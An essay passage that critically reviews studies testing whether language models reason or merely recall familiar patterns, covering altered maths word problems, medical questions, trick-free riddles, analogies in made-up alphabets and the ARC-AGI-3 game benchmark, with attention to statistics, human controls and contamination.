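Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. But many of the drops in the third column could be luck. A model that gets 88 of 100 questions right could easily get six more or six fewer on another 100 of the same difficulty, and Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov tested each model separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). Only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful because the published scores on the new questions match those of a sister model to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

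Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the critics had made the wrong assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it again when the names change, so a model whose answers vary has not understood it. But this is not a fair test, because people who understand a problem still sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

Arithmetic slips were also more likely on the new questions, because the numbers were larger. The template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths. They estimated that it would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the originals. If the other templates are similar, arithmetic explains most of that model's drop.

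Incorrect equations explain less of the drop for Gemma2-9B. When Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers, 98.9% were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new versions. For a solution with four equations, this difference lowers the chance of getting them all right by about two percentage points, but Gemma's score fell by eight.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. They compared each question with its own variations so that differences in difficulty between questions would not obscure the result. Eight models showed a significant drop, where chance alone would produce about one. In four of the eight, the drop was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. Another model, Phi-2, showed no significant drop when it could write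 a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma2-9B and the small mathematics model Mathstral were the only two for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

Changing the names and numbers in problems showed that a few small models from 2024 relied somewhat on familiar questions. This finding is much weaker than the original claim about language models in general, and GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point.

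### A clause that should change nothing

Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues doubted most of the other drops but found this one significant for every model.

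There is still doubt about whether the clauses were really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. Scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost at most two points, which could be chance. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which anyone adding up his points could reasonably take into account.

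Models may use extra facts because people rarely mention a fact for no reason. The sorting could also have removed real failures, since a clause that misleads one model may look relevant to another. But when Opus sorted the clauses, it kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop still disappeared. Neither study gave the questions to people. If most people count the small kiwis and a model doesn't, the model has made a mistake, even if its guess about what the questioner meant was reasonable.

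### The right option removed

A tester can also change a question so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models reason through medical questions or recognise patterns in them. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then checked whether this was the only right answer. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, 68 questions passed.

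Suppose a question asks which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks, and the options are A, B12, C and D. The altered version has "None of the other answers" in place of C. A student who knows that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C will see that it is missing and choose the new option. A student who has only learned to pick "C" when she sees "scurvy" will have to guess.

PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* explains that the researchers tested six models and asked them to write out their reasoning. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These are probably the numbers of right answers each model lost, because 26 out of 68 is 38%, which later papers give as the largest fall in accuracy.

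Some of the loss may come from the format. A student who half remembers the vitamin can recognise it in a list, but to choose "None of the other answers" she must either recall it or reject everything else. If she correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, she will reject all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The expert confirmed that each altered question had one right answer, but not that the altered questions were as easy as the originals. Doctors would have to answer both versions to show whether they were.

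The format alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek lost six answers and Llama lost 26 on the same questions. Llama may have relied more on familiar options, or it may have had less medical knowledge for ruling out the other options.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested people as well as models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

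Nine models answered each version ten times, and 100 adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models erred on different riddles, although their scores in the last column are about equal. People made most of their errors on genuine riddles, where they had to find a trick, while models made most of theirs on altered riddles, which had no trick. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a clever reading when the plain one was enough.

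Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. If the models were simply bad at riddles, remembering the original should make no difference to how they did on the altered one.

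The comparison on the genuine riddles is less fair. The researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept the answers of models that did. The models also answered with extended reasoning off and had one sentence to explain each answer, so they might have done better if they had been able to check their first answer.

One of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91% of all the riddles right and usually gave a plain answer when one was enough. Each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. Even so, the models as a group gave clever readings much less often on altered riddles (49.7%) than on genuine ones (82.7%), so the change must have had some effect on their answers.

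### Puzzles in a made-up alphabet

An altered riddle still looks like a riddle, and ordinary words bring associations. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models analogies from a Dutch learning website for children. A typical analogy of this kind is "horse belongs to stable as chicken belongs to what?" The models did at least as well as children aged 7 to 12. But many could still solve most of the analogies when they saw only the third word, here "chicken", so it is hard to tell whether they had used the relation between the first two words.

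Letter strings avoid this because they have no meaning to associate. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Five puzzles used the Latin alphabet, five the Greek alphabet and five a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols.

In one of the puzzles, "e f" changes to "e h", and the solver has to change "k l" in the same way. The first letter stays the same and the second moves forward two places in the alphabet, so the answer is "k n".

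The same puzzle works in the made-up alphabet, part of which runs `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `@ %` changes to `@ ^`, the second symbol has moved two places along. Making the same change to `# ~` gives `# {`. Nobody has to know the symbols beforehand, because the researchers showed everyone the list.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
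| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did about as well with the symbols as with their own alphabet, while every model got worse. To find out why, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, so it could read the list, but it often failed to use it in a puzzle. Llama struggled with the symbols even on these direct questions, which probably explains much of its drop.

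The models were at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers limited each reply to ten tokens, enough for an answer but not for any working, whereas a child could count along the list with a finger. Stevenson and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4 solved such puzzles in new alphabets by writing and running a program. The low scores therefore don't show that a model with room to work would fail.

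Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong were also defensible. Someone could read the change from "e f" to "e h" as "replace the last letter with h" and answer "k h". Answers of this kind made up 5 to 21% of the models' answers, but people never gave them. Counting them as right would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%.

### Whether the new version is harder for everyone

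The main objection to all these tests is that altering a question may make it harder or less clear for anyone, whatever method they use to answer it. The simplest check is to give people both versions. When Fascendini and colleagues removed the tricks from their riddles, the models' accuracy fell by 34 points and people's rose by 30. The altered riddles were therefore easier for people, and clear enough that people answered four in five correctly.

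Comparing changes in score can mislead if the two groups started at different levels, because a model that scores 95% on the familiar version can fall much further than a child who scores 30%. It is better to compare groups that scored about the same on the familiar version. In the Latin alphabet, Gemma-2 scored 60% and the children 62%. With the symbols, the children scored 67% and Gemma-2 14%. GPT-4o scored three points below the adults in the Latin alphabet and 41 points below them with the symbols.

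Besides matching the test takers, testers can match the questions for difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues could have drawn their new numbers from the same range as the old ones, which would have kept the arithmetic equally hard. For the medical test, a researcher could keep only the questions that doctors answer equally well in both versions.

Human controls can't rule out an obstacle that affects only models, such as the ten-token limit. They can also hide a difficulty that people have overcome through practice. Stevenson and colleagues used almost the same rules in the same order in each alphabet, so the children had already attempted ten puzzles when they reached the symbols. The models could see their earlier answers too, but children may learn more from practice. Starting half the children with the symbols would have shown how much the practice helped.

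### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple computer games without instructions. Players have to experiment to work out what the controls do and how to win. At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that leading models scored below 1%. The games were evidently clear enough for people, so the objection about unclear questions doesn't explain the models' failure.

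In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, though a reader in March might well have concluded that language models could not learn an unfamiliar game. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

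The failure in March was real, but the result covers only the models and conditions tested. A low score can't show that a failure is permanent, because that requires a reason why no later model could succeed. Conditions matter a great deal even for a single model, since Astra's two scores are almost 30 points apart. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, while the adapted one better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. The models that failed Stevenson's symbol puzzles date from 2024, so their scores are also weak evidence about current models.

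In eight months, a new kind of test can also become familiar. Developers can study the public games, write similar ones and train their models on them. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from such practice rather than from a general ability to explore. Practice isn't necessarily cheating, because children also learn to read nonwords by practising with letters and sounds. But the skill should carry over to new games, and a tester could check this by writing some that look and work quite differently from the existing ones and seeing how far the scores fall.

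Publishing the questions speeds up this process. Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 pairs of riddles with their answers, so a future model may simply reproduce memorized answers. But Apple did not release its questions with irrelevant clauses, so other researchers could not check whether the clauses were irrelevant. A program that generates new questions, like the one behind the RELIC grammar test, avoids both problems, because its makers can publish the program and still test models on questions nobody has seen. However, developers can also train models on the program's output, and the task is no longer new to a model trained on a million invented grammars.
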